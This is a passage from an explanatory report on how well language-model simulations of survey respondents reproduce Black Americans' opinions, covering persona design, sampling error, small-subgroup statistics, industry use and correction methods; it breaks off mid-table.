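In September 2025, Verasight tested whether a model does better when it has more information about the person it is simulating (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2025, *The Limits of Synthetic Samples in Survey Research*). The researchers started with the best model from Verasight's first test and personas based on 1,500 real adults. They added public records of whether each person had voted in a 2024 party primary and in that year's general election, but not how the person voted. They also told the model to reason step by step.

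A second version used GPT-5 with the same additions. The third also included the person's opinion of Trump's tariffs. The researchers compared all three with the original simulation on approval of Trump, voting intentions for Congress, and whether to deport most undocumented immigrants or give them a path to legal status.

All three new versions were less accurate than the original on approval of Trump, and the one with the most information was the least accurate. That version was the most accurate on voting for Congress, where it came within one point of the survey, but its error on immigration was 11.3 points.

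The added attitudes improved agreement with individual respondents but did not correct the overall percentages, and sometimes made them less accurate. Morris and colleagues suspect that the model assigned undecided people to the wrong side. Choosing the most likely answer could have a similar effect, since it improves individual matches without necessarily improving the overall percentages.

Morris and colleagues added the voting records and the step-by-step instruction together, so the test cannot separate their effects. Only the tariff question was added on its own. They report larger errors for subgroups than for the whole sample but give no figures for Black respondents, so the test does not show whether the extra facts reduced the 15-point error on disapproval of Trump.

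Changing the model can affect the results as much as changing the persona. In Verasight's first test, quoted in FlowingData's *real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025), errors on Trump approval and congressional voting ranged from 4 to 23 points across models.

The disclosure audit examined in more detail how models use a person's background. In one test, Wang and colleagues kept each person's eight real answers but replaced the demographic profile with that of someone chosen at random, so a Black panel member's answers might appear beside a White person's profile. They then sorted the simulated answers in two ways and counted how many of the real differences between groups appeared.

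The typical model reproduced 36% of the differences when the researchers sorted by the profile in the prompt, but only 12% when they sorted by the traits of the person who had given the eight answers. The models evidently responded more to the demographic labels than to what people had said. These figures combine all the traits, so the effect of race alone could be larger or smaller.

This suggests that a few real answers may not stop a model from stereotyping a Black respondent, though the eight answers were generally on different topics from the question being simulated. Lee and colleagues' covariates were much more closely related to belief in global warming, so they probably had more influence.

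Removing race from the prompt is unlikely to help. Wang and colleagues cut the background facts in their prompts from 15 to four, and race was one of the facts they removed. The share of real group differences that the typical model reproduced fell by 7.6 to 14.0 percentage points for traits no longer in the prompt, compared with at most 2.5 points for traits that remained. Omitting race may avoid some stereotypes, but the model will also miss real differences between Black and White opinion.

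### The order of the traits

"I am a Black woman and a Democrat" contains the same information as "I am a Democrat and a Black woman". A simulation should not give different results for the two, but Shor and colleagues found that order could matter. They took 200 respondents, put the facts in their personas into 100 random orders, and had GPT-3.5 answer 30 policy questions each time. The results for the four questions on the environment were:

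| Policy | Average support | Lowest | Highest | Range in points (before rounding) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcing clean air and water laws | 65.0% | 61.3% | 68.7% | 7.4 |
| Regulating carbon dioxide | 67.4% | 63.4% | 71.9% | 8.5 |
| Raising fuel efficiency standards | 66.2% | 62.9% | 71.6% | 8.7 |
| Requiring renewable energy | 66.5% | 62.2% | 71.8% | 9.5 |

Answers to some other questions varied more. Support for cutting police spending ranged from 36% to 52%, so a researcher could have reported either minority or majority support. The widest range, from 21% to 41%, was on a question about abortion in cases of rape, incest or danger to the mother's life.

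The ranges make the problem look worse than it usually is, because they depend on the two most extreme results out of 100. On the environmental questions, the standard deviation across orders was only 1.5 to 1.7 points, so most orders gave a figure within about 3 points of the average.

Some of this variation may come from randomness in the model's replies rather than the order of the traits. If GPT-3.5 chose its replies at random, with a 95% probability of giving its preferred answer for each persona, the standard deviation across repeated runs of 200 personas would be about 1.5 points even with the traits in a fixed order. That is nearly as large as the figures for the environmental questions. Repeating one order 100 times would show how much of the variation came from random replies.

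However, random replies cannot fully explain the abortion result. With average support of 30.6% and 200 independent answers, they could produce a standard deviation of at most 3.3 points. The observed figure was 4.0, so the order probably did affect the answers to that question.

Shor and colleagues did not report this test by race. A random sample of 200 people from their survey would include only about 26 Black respondents, too few to study reliably. It is therefore unknown whether mentioning race before party makes simulated Black respondents more or less liberal. Researchers can reduce the risk that order skews the results by presenting each persona's details in several random orders and averaging the answers, which takes more model runs but no new survey data.

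### Whether "don't know" is an option

Some people have no opinion on a question. If the simulation doesn't allow for this, the model has to put them on one side or the other.

Suppose that, of 100 Black respondents, 70 disapprove of a president, 22 approve and 8 don't know. A model correctly simulates the 92 who have opinions but has no "don't know" option for the other 8. If it counts all 8 as disapproving because most of them are Democrats, simulated disapproval is 78%, which is 8 points too high. If it splits them evenly, simulated disapproval is 74%, which is 4 points too high.

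Two teams with identical simulated and real answers could also report different errors if only one of them leaves undecided people out of the survey figure. Leaving out the 8 undecided people raises real disapproval from 70% to 76%, because 70 is divided by 92 instead of 100. A simulated figure of 76% would then match the survey, but it would be 6 points too high if the undecided people were included.

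Offering an option for undecided respondents may not be enough, since the best model in Verasight's first test almost never chose it. But undecided respondents can't account for the whole 15-point error on Trump. Even if 6% of Black respondents were undecided, twice the share in the whole sample, and the model answered "disapprove" for all of them, that would explain only 6 of the 15 points.

On global warming, the direction of the effect could depend on what the persona includes. If it includes only demographics, a model that tends to give pro-climate answers would probably simulate undecided Black respondents as believers. If it also includes covariates showing that a person rarely discusses warming and doesn't consider it important, the model might instead simulate that person as a disbeliever.

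## What small samples of Black respondents can and cannot show

Researchers measure a simulation's errors against a survey of real people, and many of those surveys include only 100 to 200 Black respondents. A different sample of that size would have given somewhat different answers, so some of a language model's apparent error may come from chance differences in who took the survey.

### Margins of error

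For a percentage from a simple random sample, the margin of error at 95% confidence is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share of people giving an answer and n is the number of people asked. The margin is widest when opinion is evenly split, and halving it takes four times as many people.

Weighting usually widens the margin, because an estimate that counts some respondents for more than others depends more heavily on fewer people. The design effect measures how much this increases the variance. Its weighting part is approximately

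design effect = n × (sum of squared weights) / (sum of weights)²

If half of 100 Black respondents have a weight of 0.5 and the other half have a weight of 1.5, the design effect is 100 × 125 / 100² = 1.25, so the sample is only as informative as 80 equally weighted people. The margin of error grows by the square root of the design effect, or 12% in this case.

The table applies the formula to the Black respondents in five studies. The design effect of 1.5 in the last column is only an illustration.

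| Black respondents | Number | Assumed percentage | Margin (points) | Margin with a design effect of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 105 | 50% | 9.6 | 11.7 |
| Lee and colleagues, one survey wave | about 130 | 80% | 6.9 | 8.4 |
| Morris, June 2025 poll | about 180 | 70% | 6.7 | 8.2 |
| *Random Silicon Sampling*, climate question | 417 | 42% | 4.7 | 5.8 |
| Shor and colleagues, Black Republicans | 121 | 50% | 8.9 | 10.9 |
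| Shor and colleagues, Black independents | 514 | 50% | 4.3 | 5.3 |
| Shor and colleagues, Black Democrats | 1,682 | 50% | 2.4 | 2.9 |

Sampling error is unlikely to explain the 15-point error that Morris found on disapproval of Donald Trump, even if the estimate of 180 Black respondents is badly wrong. The margin of error would reach 15 points only if the poll had about 36 Black respondents, or if the design effect for 180 were about 5.

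The size of Lee and colleagues' Black sample is also an estimate. *Climate Change in the American Mind: Data, Tools, and Trends* (Ballew, Leiserowitz and colleagues, 2019) describes 17 waves of the same climate survey with 20,024 respondents in total, or about 1,180 per wave. If 11% were Black, a wave would include about 130 Black respondents. A sample of that size could reveal an underestimate of 15 points but not reliably one of 4. The summary by the George Mason University Center for Climate Change Communication doesn't give the size of GPT-4's underestimate, so it could be within the margin of error.

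Sample size weakens one earlier result. In *Random Silicon Sampling*, GPT-3.5's figure for Black respondents on climate change and the weather was 3.3 points above the real one. The published percentages and test statistic are consistent with samples of 417 real and 440 simulated Black respondents. The margin of error for the difference is then 6.6 points, so the result doesn't show that GPT-3.5 overestimated Black concern. The 15-point underestimate for White respondents is far outside its margin of about 2 points. The evidence that the model exaggerated the racial gap therefore comes almost entirely from its error about White Americans.

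Chance in who took the survey explains little of GPT-3.5's error in the study by Shor and colleagues. A model that gave the true level of support for every policy would still appear to be off by an average of up to 3.6 points when compared with the 121 Black Republicans surveyed, and by up to 1 point when compared with the 1,682 Black Democrats. GPT-3.5's mean errors were 26.9 points for Black Republicans and 20.8 points for Black Democrats.

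For Black Democrats, the number of questions is a bigger limitation than the number of respondents. GPT-3.5's errors for them had a standard deviation of 17.5 points across the 30 policy issues. If those issues are treated as a sample of all the policies a pollster might ask about, the mean error has a standard error of about 3 points, however many people take part. The mean error was 4.3 points higher for Black Democrats than for White Democrats. Comparing the two groups issue by issue would be more precise, because some issues are hard to simulate for both.

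### Thousands of answers from 105 people

Kim and colleagues analysed 11,951 pairs of simulated and real answers for Black respondents, but the real answers came from only 105 people. These people answered 20 questions, giving at most 2,100 answers, and the researchers compared each one with simulated answers from up to six models.

The pairs are not independent. If a woman worries about global warming much more than her persona suggests, all six models will probably underestimate her concern on most of the 20 questions, so her 114 or so pairs mostly reflect the same fact about her.

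Statisticians express this as an effective number of observations:

effective number = N / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here N is the number of pairs, m is the number of pairs per person, and r is the correlation between errors for the same person. If r were 0.2, the 11,951 pairs would provide about as much information as 500 independent ones. Asking the same 105 people a thousand more questions would barely help, because the effective number of pairs cannot exceed 105 / 0.2 = 525.

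Kim and colleagues correctly clustered their standard errors by respondent, which allows each person's errors to be correlated. The coefficient for Black respondents is +0.030 with a clustered standard error of 0.013, so it is 2.3 standard errors from zero. Judging by the variances in their supplement, treating every pair as independent would have given a standard error of only 0.002 or 0.003, putting the coefficient at least ten standard errors from zero.

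Standard errors clustered by respondent account for chance in which people were sampled, but not in which models or questions were chosen. A different set of six models might give a different average.

The test with shorter personas used even fewer people. Most versions produced about 60,000 pairs, but the five random draws together probably included only about 44 different Black respondents, since some people would have appeared in more than one draw.

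When the persona gave only race, the models' error was 0.076 answer points lower for Black respondents than for White ones. The spread between people in the main analysis suggests a standard error of about 0.10 for that comparison, so the true difference could be zero or slightly in the other direction. There may still have been a real change between the full and shortened personas, because the human answers stay the same when the persona changes. To check, Kim and colleagues would need to compare the two versions for the same people.

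### How many very conservative Black men?

The largest error in Kim and colleagues' study, about −0.22, is a regression prediction for very conservative Black men. The paper doesn't report how many of these men were in the sample, but its other figures allow an estimate.

The average errors were −0.19 for very conservative Black men, +0.05 for very conservative Black women and −0.155 for the two together. If the share of men in this group is s, then

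−0.19 × s + 0.05 × (1 − s) = −0.155

which gives s = 0.85. Across all races, 9.1% of the sample was very conservative. The same percentage of 105 Black respondents would be about ten people, of whom eight or nine would be men. The averages would also fit six men and one woman.

With so few people, a single respondent can change the result. Suppose one of eight men had an average error of −0.50, perhaps because he is religiously conservative but very worried about the climate, and the other seven averaged about −0.15. Without him, the group's average error would be about a fifth smaller.

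The published standard error for this group, 0.069, is probably also too small, because clustered standard errors tend to understate uncertainty when a coefficient depends on a handful of people. The evidence for the contrast with very conservative Black women is even weaker, since it may rest on one or two women.

Black Republicans are just as scarce in ordinary polls. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Racial and Ethnic Differences on US Climate Policy* draws on a 2023 survey in which Black people made up 12% of respondents but only 2% of Republicans. At the rate in Shor and colleagues' data, a poll of 1,000 people would include about seven Black Republicans.

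### Comparing each person with their own simulation

The margins of error in the table apply to the human percentages. The margin for the simulation's error, the gap between the simulated and human percentages, is often smaller because each simulated respondent is based on a real one. If a sample happens to include unusually many Black Republicans, the simulation will include the same number, so some of that chance variation will cancel out.

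For a yes/no question, the margin depends on how often the two answers disagree:

margin = 1.96 × √((d − e²) / n)

Here d is the share of people whose simulated answer differs from their real one, and e is the signed error. For an error of 15 points and 180 Black respondents, the results are:

| Simulated answers that match | Margin for the 15-point error |
|---|---|
| 64% (what chance alone would produce) | 8.5 points |
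| 80% | 6.2 points |
| 85% (the most possible with this error) | 5.2 points |

Morris found that about 80% of simulated answers on Trump matched the real respondents' answers across the whole sample. If the same rate held for Black respondents, the true error would probably be between 9 and 21 points. Researchers can't make this calculation when they invent the personas, because the simulated people have no real counterparts.

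Pairing helped much less in the climate study. In Kim and colleagues' regressions, the difference between Black and White respondents had a standard error of 0.013 in the human answers and 0.006 in the simulated ones. If these two differences had been unrelated, the gap between them would have had a standard error of about 0.014. The actual standard error was 0.013, so pairing reduced it by less than a tenth.

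This is because a persona contains a person's demographics and politics, and the regression had already adjusted for nearly all of those. The remaining variation was mostly individual opinion, which the models had no information about. Pairing would probably help more if the personas included climate covariates.

### Many subgroups and some lucky results

A test at the usual 5% level gives a false positive one time in 20 when there is no effect. Kim and colleagues' separate regressions for four racial groups have 16 coefficients each, 64 in total. About three should be significant by chance even if no trait affected the errors. Ten were significant, so some are probably real, but the regressions can't show which.

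Two of the 16 coefficients for Black respondents were statistically significant at the 5% level, and both concern people who are very conservative. If the 16 tests were independent and there were no real effects, the chance of at least one false positive would be 56%.

The main result for Black respondents is also less secure than it appears in the paper. The table marks the coefficient of +0.030 with two stars, which its key defines as p < 0.01, but the standard error of 0.013 gives a p-value of about 0.02. The key from a neighbouring table, in which two stars mean p < 0.05, fits better. The same regression compared three racial groups with White respondents. A Bonferroni correction would divide the 5% threshold by these three tests, lowering it to 0.017, and the result would probably narrowly miss it.

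This correction may be too strict. Lee and colleagues had already reported an error for Black Americans, so there was good reason to examine that comparison first. If Kim and colleagues had registered it in advance as their main test, they would not have needed to correct for the other two. There was no such reason to single out the subgroup of very conservative Black men.

Choi and colleagues faced a similar problem when they scored how well their best simulator reproduced the links between people's traits and their answers. The score was 0.85 for everyone and 0.40 for conservatives, but they sensibly called the differences between subgroups only suggestive because the small groups had wide confidence intervals.

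### A non-significant error is not an accurate simulation

Small samples can also hide errors. Kim and colleagues found a difference of 0.042 between the errors for moderate Black women and men, which was not statistically significant. However, its 95% range runs from about −0.02 to +0.10, so the true difference could be more than twice the gender gap in real climate concern across all races.

If the true difference were 0.042, a study this size would find a significant result only about 29% of the time. If an auditor reported "no significant gender bias", the reason would usually be that the study had too little data.

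Test statistics can mislead in the same way when researchers use them to rank groups. On its climate question, *Random Silicon Sampling* reports a chi-squared statistic, a measure of how unlikely a mismatch is to be chance, alongside the KL divergence, which measures the mismatch itself:

| Group | Chi-squared | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 30.0 | 0.14 |
| Hispanic | 29.4 | 0.43 |
| White | 1,025.0 | 0.37 |

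GPT-3.5 did about equally well for Black and Hispanic respondents and much worse for White ones when measured by chi-squared, but it did worst for Hispanic respondents when measured by divergence. The percentages imply that the survey included only 97 Hispanic respondents, compared with 417 Black and roughly 3,400 White ones. Chi-squared grows with sample size, so the chi-squared results mainly reflect how many people from each group the survey reached.

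### More simulated respondents don't add real ones

Generating another 10,000 simulated Black respondents costs little, but the comparison still depends on the people in the benchmark survey. If n real people and m separately generated simulated ones are both evenly split on a question, the margin for the difference between them is

margin = 1.96 × √(0.25 / n + 0.25 / m)

With 105 real and 105 simulated respondents, the margin of error for the difference between the two groups is 13.5 points. It falls to 10.0 with 1,050 simulated respondents and to 9.6 with 105,000. Adding more simulated respondents can't lower it further, because 9.6 points is the margin for the 105 real people alone.

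Adding models has the same limitation. A seventh model would have given Kim and colleagues up to 2,100 more pairs of answers for the same Black respondents.

### People missing from the panel

Margins of error assume that every Black American had a known chance of being included. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their survey may miss people whom online panels underrepresent. Their panel covers homes and phone numbers outside institutions, so it excludes people in prisons and nursing homes. People who move often or distrust researchers may also be less likely to join.

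The resulting error does not depend on the sample size:

error = share of the group missing × difference between those included and those missing

If a panel misses 10% of Black adults, and 60% of those it misses are worried about global warming compared with 80% of those it reaches, the survey will overstate worry by 2 points. That error is small when the margin of error is 10 points, but it matters in a sample of thousands, where the margin may be only 2 points. A model that simulated all Black Americans perfectly would appear to underestimate their worry when compared with this survey.

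### Better designs

The number of Black respondents a study needs depends on its purpose. The table assumes equal weights and a general sample that is 12% Black. The costs are based on the price Morris and colleagues give for Verasight's panel, about $65,000 to $70,000 for 15,000 interviews, or roughly $4.50 per interview. A panel recruited by random sampling would cost considerably more.

| Purpose | Black respondents | General sample | Approximate cost |
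|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate a percentage to within 5 points | 385 | 3,200 | $14,000 |
| Detect the gender difference of 0.042 in Kim and colleagues' study, with 80% power | 420 | 3,500 | $16,000 |
| Show that a model's error is under 5 points | 690 | 5,700 | $26,000 |
| Estimate a percentage to within 3 points | 1,070 | 8,900 | $40,000 |

#### Pooling survey waves

The cheapest option is to combine existing surveys. Ten waves like the one Kim and colleagues used would include about 1,050 Black respondents, enough for a margin of error of 3 points. Schuldt (2023) presented a chart, drawn from a 2021 study, that combined Yale and George Mason surveys from 2009 to 2018 to show concern by race and party together.

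Ten waves at two a year cover five years, so pooling them works best if opinion is stable. Resources for the Future's *Climate Insights 2020*, which pools surveys to estimate opinion in individual states, relies on 1992 research that found that public opinion seldom changes abruptly and that demographic groups tend to move together. If Black opinion has moved separately from everyone else's, the pooled figure will be an average that doesn't match Black opinion in any one year.

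A model asked in 2026 to imitate someone surveyed in 2021 may give an answer suited to 2026. The prompt should therefore state the survey date, and researchers should check whether the model's error changes from one survey wave to the next.

Pooling waves doesn't solve the problem of very rare groups. Each wave includes about eight very conservative Black men, so reaching 100 would take 12 or 13 waves, or around six years.

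#### Oversampling

A pollster can recruit extra Black respondents, then weight the Black sample down to its share of the population when calculating national figures. Academic surveys designed this way have reached more than 4,000 Black respondents, which gives a margin of error of about 1.5 points before any design effect.

Oversampling Black respondents measures opinion at a single moment, so it suits new questions and recent events. If a panel has already recorded its members' race, researchers can invite more Black members without paying for thousands of unneeded interviews. But the extra respondents come from the same panel, so if the panel reaches too few young Black men, the oversample probably will too.

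#### Multilevel regression with poststratification

Multilevel regression with poststratification estimates opinion in small groups by using information from larger ones. The regression pulls each group's estimate towards what the group's traits would predict, and does so more strongly when the group has few respondents. The researcher then averages the estimates, weighting each by the group's size in the census.

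In a simple version, the estimate for one group is

estimate = k × group's own average + (1 − k) × prediction from its traits

where k is close to 1 for large groups and close to 0 for tiny ones. For eight very conservative Black men with an average error of −0.19, suppose that k is 0.5 and that race, gender and ideology taken separately predict an error of −0.05. The estimate is −0.12, which is less dramatic and probably closer to the truth.

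The method assumes that a small group resembles the groups it shares traits with. Shor and colleagues note that such assumptions may not always hold and that very sparse groups remain a problem. The assumption is especially questionable here because, in Kim and colleagues' survey, the gender gap among Black respondents was the reverse of the gap among White respondents. A regression that relied heavily on data from White respondents could erase that difference.

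Smoothing the benchmark could make a language model look more accurate than it is. If the model wrongly predicts the national gender gap among Black Americans, and the benchmark has been smoothed towards the same gap, the two will match. Researchers should let the gender difference vary by race in the regression used for smoothing, and publish the unsmoothed figures too.

#### Testing for accuracy

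An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the simulation. The researcher decides beforehand how large an error is tolerable, say 5 points either way, and declares the simulation accurate only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the error is within that range. With too few respondents, the interval is too wide and the simulation fails the test.

If 80% of simulated answers match the real ones, the interval with 105 Black respondents extends about 7 points on either side of the estimate, so the simulation could not pass a 5-point test even if its measured error were exactly zero. With 690 respondents, a simulation with no true error would pass about 80% of the time.

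To estimate the error in an ordinary poll, Morris and colleagues repeatedly drew 1,000 people from their real interviews and measured how far each sample's results strayed from the full results. They call this error the sampling floor. The same method would work for Black respondents, with samples of about 120, the number in a poll of 1,000. On an evenly split question, the average deviation would be about 3.6 points for 120 people, compared with 1.3 for the full 1,000. A simulation of Black opinion that was off by 4 points would be about as accurate as the Black subgroup in an ordinary poll.

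#### Comparing accuracy between groups

Parity measures test whether a model simulates some groups less well than others. Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues introduce one, the Fidelity Parity Ratio, in *Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates*. They had 193 people and five open models rate stereotypes of 50 identity groups, and measured the distance between the human and simulated ratings. For race, among other traits, every model's ratio was below four-fifths, a threshold that American regulators have long used to screen for discrimination in hiring.

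That study concerns what people think of various groups, not what members of those groups think, so it is not evidence about simulated Black opinion. A similar ratio could still be useful in an opinion study if researchers allow for sample size. On an evenly split question, a model that exactly matched the views of Black and White Americans would still appear to be wrong by an average of 3.9 points against 105 Black respondents and 1.6 points against 648 White respondents. Dividing the smaller error by the larger gives 0.40, so a perfectly fair model would fail the four-fifths test. Researchers could remove the problem by repeatedly drawing samples of 105 White respondents and using those for the comparison.

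The result also depends on whether the ratio compares errors or accuracy. If the errors are 10 points for one group and 5 for another, the ratio of errors is 0.50, which fails, but the ratio of accuracies is 90% divided by 95%, or 0.95, which passes easily. A model that is off by 30 points for every group has perfect parity, so researchers should report each group's signed error beside the ratio.

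Flattening needs a separate check because, as *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) points out, one distance score cannot distinguish a model that produces convincing typical cases from one that covers the whole population. Two measures from machine learning can make this distinction. Precision is the share of simulated people who resemble some real person, and recall is the share of real people who resemble some simulated one. A model that made every Black persona a worried Democrat would have high precision, because many such people exist, but low recall, because it would omit everyone else. Estimating recall for Black conservatives still requires enough real Black conservatives in the survey.

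## Uses, possible harms and attempted corrections

Outside research, the consequences of an error in simulated Black opinion depend on who relies on the answers and for what purpose. Most known users in 2026 are polling and market research companies, and some of the largest are still testing the method or limiting what they use it for.

### Who uses simulated opinion

Gallup is working with Simile, a company founded by Stanford researchers, to build simulated respondents from in-depth interviews with about 1,000 members of Gallup's American panel. Marlar and Ritter report in *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses* that early results for the general public were close enough to justify more work, particularly on topics the interviews had covered. They also say Gallup will not use simulated answers in its published estimates of public opinion. Gallup plans to test how well the simulations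 reproduce patterns across demographic groups, so it has not yet shown whether they work for Black Americans.

YouGov sells a product called Parallax, which pairs simulated versions of its panel members with quick surveys of real ones. The real surveys supply the margin of error. YouGov says Parallax cannot replace studies that track opinion over time, but it has a commercial reason to say so because it earns most of its revenue from such studies. Ipsos is developing simulated panels with a Stanford laboratory. Pew has tested the method but does not use AI to simulate public opinion, according to comments by its vice president Courtney Kennedy in *Pew Research warns AI-generated polling and fake respondents threaten survey accuracy* (2026).

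In market research, Simile displays endorsements from executives at the Brazilian bank Itaú and the investment firm Garnett Station Partners. FiftyPlusOne's *Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"* (2026) reports that Simile raised $100 million in February 2026, and that the survey software company Qualtrics now lets clients combine real and simulated panels. Some published evidence is encouraging for these customers. Lagonsin's *AI synthetic audience matches human polling in study* (2026) reports that a team led by researchers in London and New York found that a simulated audience closely matched real online samples. But the 7,755 participants were in the United Kingdom, so the study has little bearing on Black Americans.

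Less is known about how political campaigns use simulated respondents. FiftyPlusOne, a poll aggregator, cites a 2024 news report that the company Aaru had used AI agents instead of human respondents in election-related work. Academic researchers mostly publish tests of simulated respondents, though some also use the simulations to try out questionnaires.

Federal agencies also use language models to analyze public comments. Kim and colleagues count at least seven agencies that were using AI tools for this purpose in 2024. The Department of the Interior's tool, for example, processes millions of comments submitted under an environmental law. Such tools sort what people wrote instead of generating the answers that make up a silicon sample. They could still misread comments by Black Americans, but Kim and colleagues did not test one, and they call for field studies of how agencies use them.

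### How an error could cause harm

The effect of a simulation error depends on the decision it informs as well as on whether the simulated figure is too high or too low. Suppose a simulation estimates that 65% of Black residents are worried about global warming when the true figure is 80%. A climate agency that holds public meetings where it expects the most interest might then hold fewer in Black neighbourhoods, giving residents less say in decisions about flooding or heat. If the agency instead aimed its outreach at people who were not yet worried, the same error would lead it to hold more meetings there.

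Simulated polls could lead a campaign to overestimate Black voters' loyalty. In Verasight's first test, 85% of simulated Black respondents disapproved of Donald Trump, compared with 70% of real ones. A Democratic campaign that wanted to persuade everyone who did not disapprove of him would budget for conversations with 15% of Black voters instead of 30%. Some voters it was counting on might then stay home or vote for the other side.

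Both examples are hypothetical. Nobody appears to have documented a decision that harmed Black Americans because of an error in simulated opinion. Kim and colleagues describe possible consequences, including misdirected outreach and distorted research, but do not examine actual decisions. The lack of documented cases is weak evidence that such harm is rare, because campaigns and companies seldom publish the research behind their decisions and can't discover such an error without surveying real people.

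Accurate simulations could also cause harm. Kim and Lee (2023) warn in *AI-Augmented Surveys* that a model might reveal opinions that people had chosen not to share. Simulating individual Black Americans more accurately would increase this risk.

### The case for simulating people whom polls miss

Marlar and Ritter list modelling the responses of hard-to-reach groups as a possible use of simulation. Even an imperfect simulation may look attractive when a poll includes only 100 Black respondents, with a margin of error of 10 points for that group.

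Researchers have the fewest real answers for checking a model's simulations of the groups that are hardest to survey. In *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, guidance for the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the main professional body for American pollsters, Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026) suspect that models are less accurate for the groups that cost the most to survey. They also consider it especially risky to use models to fill in groups that are sparse or absent in the human data.

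Checking the model properly would also use up much of the saving. Showing that a simulation's error is under 5 percentage points takes about 690 real Black respondents, and a survey of that size would itself measure Black opinion to within 3.7 points. The simulation would be worthwhile only if researchers could then trust it on other questions without checking it again. Rothschild and colleagues advise against assuming that a model that performs well in one use will do so in another.

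Simulation could still help researchers decide whom to survey. Rothschild and colleagues suggest using it before fieldwork to identify groups that need closer study. If several models gave very different answers for Black women, for instance, a pollster could recruit more Black women. A mistake at this stage might waste money, but the published results would come from real people.

### Tuning a model on survey answers

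Kim and Lee tried to improve predictions by training on real survey answers. They used General Social Survey data from 1972 to 2021, covering 68,846 people and 3,699 questions, and reduced the answers to each question to two options. They used the language model Alpaca-7B to turn the wording of each question into a list of numbers, then trained a smaller network to combine these with numbers representing the respondent and the survey year. They gave the network respondents' answers, party and ideology, but not their race.

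The researchers hid some answers and tested whether the network could predict them. They measured its performance with the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen "yes" above a randomly chosen "no". Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. They compared the network with matrix factorization, which finds patterns in the answers without using the questions' text.

| Task | Method | White respondents | Black respondents | Gap |
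|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filling in individual answers | Language model | 0.872 | 0.854 | 0.018 |
| Filling in individual answers | Matrix factorization | 0.860 | 0.843 | 0.017 |
| Filling in whole years | Language model | 0.836 | 0.819 | 0.017 |
| Filling in whole years | Matrix factorization | 0.738 | 0.718 | 0.020 |

Both methods were slightly less accurate for Black respondents. Because the gap was about the same without the language model, Kim and Lee think it probably reflects how strongly people's opinions correlate with one another, rather than bias in the model's training text. But their design could hardly have detected such bias, because the language model was given only the questions and was never asked to answer as a Black person. The network also had fewer Black respondents to learn from, since they made up only about 14% of the survey.

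The AUC doesn't show the direction of an error. A model could overestimate every Black respondent's chance of saying "yes" by 10 points and still rank the answers correctly. The study therefore doesn't show whether tuning reduces the signed error for Black respondents.

Tuning made predictions more accurate overall. On the 2018 survey, Kim and Lee's model filled in 79% of hidden answers correctly, compared with 64% for GPT-4o given only demographics. Their model was much weaker on questions entirely absent from its training data, as a pollster's new question would be. Only 17.5% of its estimates of public opinion on such questions came within 5 points of the real figure, compared with 92% when it was filling in individual answers. Kim and Lee advise against using the predictions directly for high-stakes decisions.

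The gains from tuning that *AlignSurvey* reported for other groups don't establish that Black Americans would benefit in the same way.

### Personas built from long interviews

In 2024, Stanford researchers used two-hour interviews with about 1,000 Americans as personas, so that the model had each person's own account of their life instead of a few demographic labels. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (Ku, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the simulated respondents matched people's answers to the General Social Survey 85% as well as the people matched their own answers when they took it again. If people repeated 80% of their answers, a score of 85% would mean that the simulations matched 68% of their answers.

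Using interviews instead of demographic personas also slightly reduced the already small difference in accuracy between the best- and worst-simulated racial groups, from about 3 percentage points to about 2. Accuracy here means how often simulated answers matched real ones, so the result doesn't show whether the simulated Black respondents had been too liberal or too conservative, or whether the interviews corrected that.

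Basing simulations on long interviews can't make up for a shortage of Black respondents, because each simulated person requires a real one who has agreed to be interviewed. If 120 of 1,000 interviewees are Black, the margin of error for Black opinion is about 9 percentage points, even if the model simulates all 120 perfectly. The method does let researchers ask the simulations new questions without contacting the interviewees again.

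### Personas built from earlier answers

Panel companies already hold years of answers from their members, which makes past surveys a cheaper source of detail than interviews. Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, tested such personas on a Dutch panel. In one task, three models predicted how 500 people had answered questions in 2023. The results for GPT-5.4 were:

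| Information about the person | Answers matched | Distance from the real distribution of answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8% | 0.53 |
| 34 background facts | 50.7% | 0.38 |
| Background facts and a summary of earlier answers | 52.1% | 0.34 |
| The same, plus the earlier answers closest in meaning to the question | 53.1% | 0.31 |

Earlier answers helped, but most of the improvement in the distribution came from the background facts. Accuracy was similar across genders, ages and household types, but Jia and colleagues did not compare racial groups. The models did worst with people whose patterns of answers were rare, which could be a problem for Black Americans whose combination of views is uncommon nationally.

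Ku and colleagues ran a similar test on a survey taken after Taiwan's January 2024 elections. They gave each language model 28 of a person's answers, along with demographics and the national results, and asked it to predict that person's answers to 14 other questions. The best language model was right 52% of the time. Always choosing the most common answer was right 47% of the time, as was a conventional statistical model that had only demographics. Another conventional model, which had the 28 answers and could learn from other respondents' data, was right 58% of the time.

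Neither study included Black Americans. The American evidence is less encouraging. Pew's digital twins also drew on panel members' earlier answers, which may have reduced errors for Black adults, but the twins were still especially error-prone for this group.

### Correcting the estimate with real answers

Researchers can also leave the model as it is, measure its error on a small sample of real people and adjust the result:

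corrected estimate = simulated mean + average (human answer − simulated answer) in the checked sample

Suppose 85% of a very large set of simulated Black respondents disapprove of a president. A researcher asks 100 real Black people the same question and also simulates those 100 people. If 70% of the real people and 84% of their simulated counterparts disapprove, the simulated figure is 14 points too high, so the corrected estimate is 85 − 14 = 71%.

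Rothschild and colleagues recommend including at least some human respondents in any study that would otherwise use only simulated ones. They point to prediction-powered inference, a family of methods that use human responses to correct model predictions, as a way to calculate the uncertainty of the combined result.

If the model simulates enough respondents that chance differences among them no longer matter, the earlier formula for comparing each person with their own simulation also gives the margin of error for the corrected estimate. The margin then depends on how many Black people the researcher compares with their simulations, not on how many the model simulates.

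The next table shows how much the simulation adds to a checked sample of 100 Black respondents when true disapproval is 70% and the simulation overestimates it by 15 points. Without the simulation, the sample's margin of error would be 9.0 points.

| Simulated answers that match | Margin after correction | Real respondents needed for the same margin |
|---|---|---|
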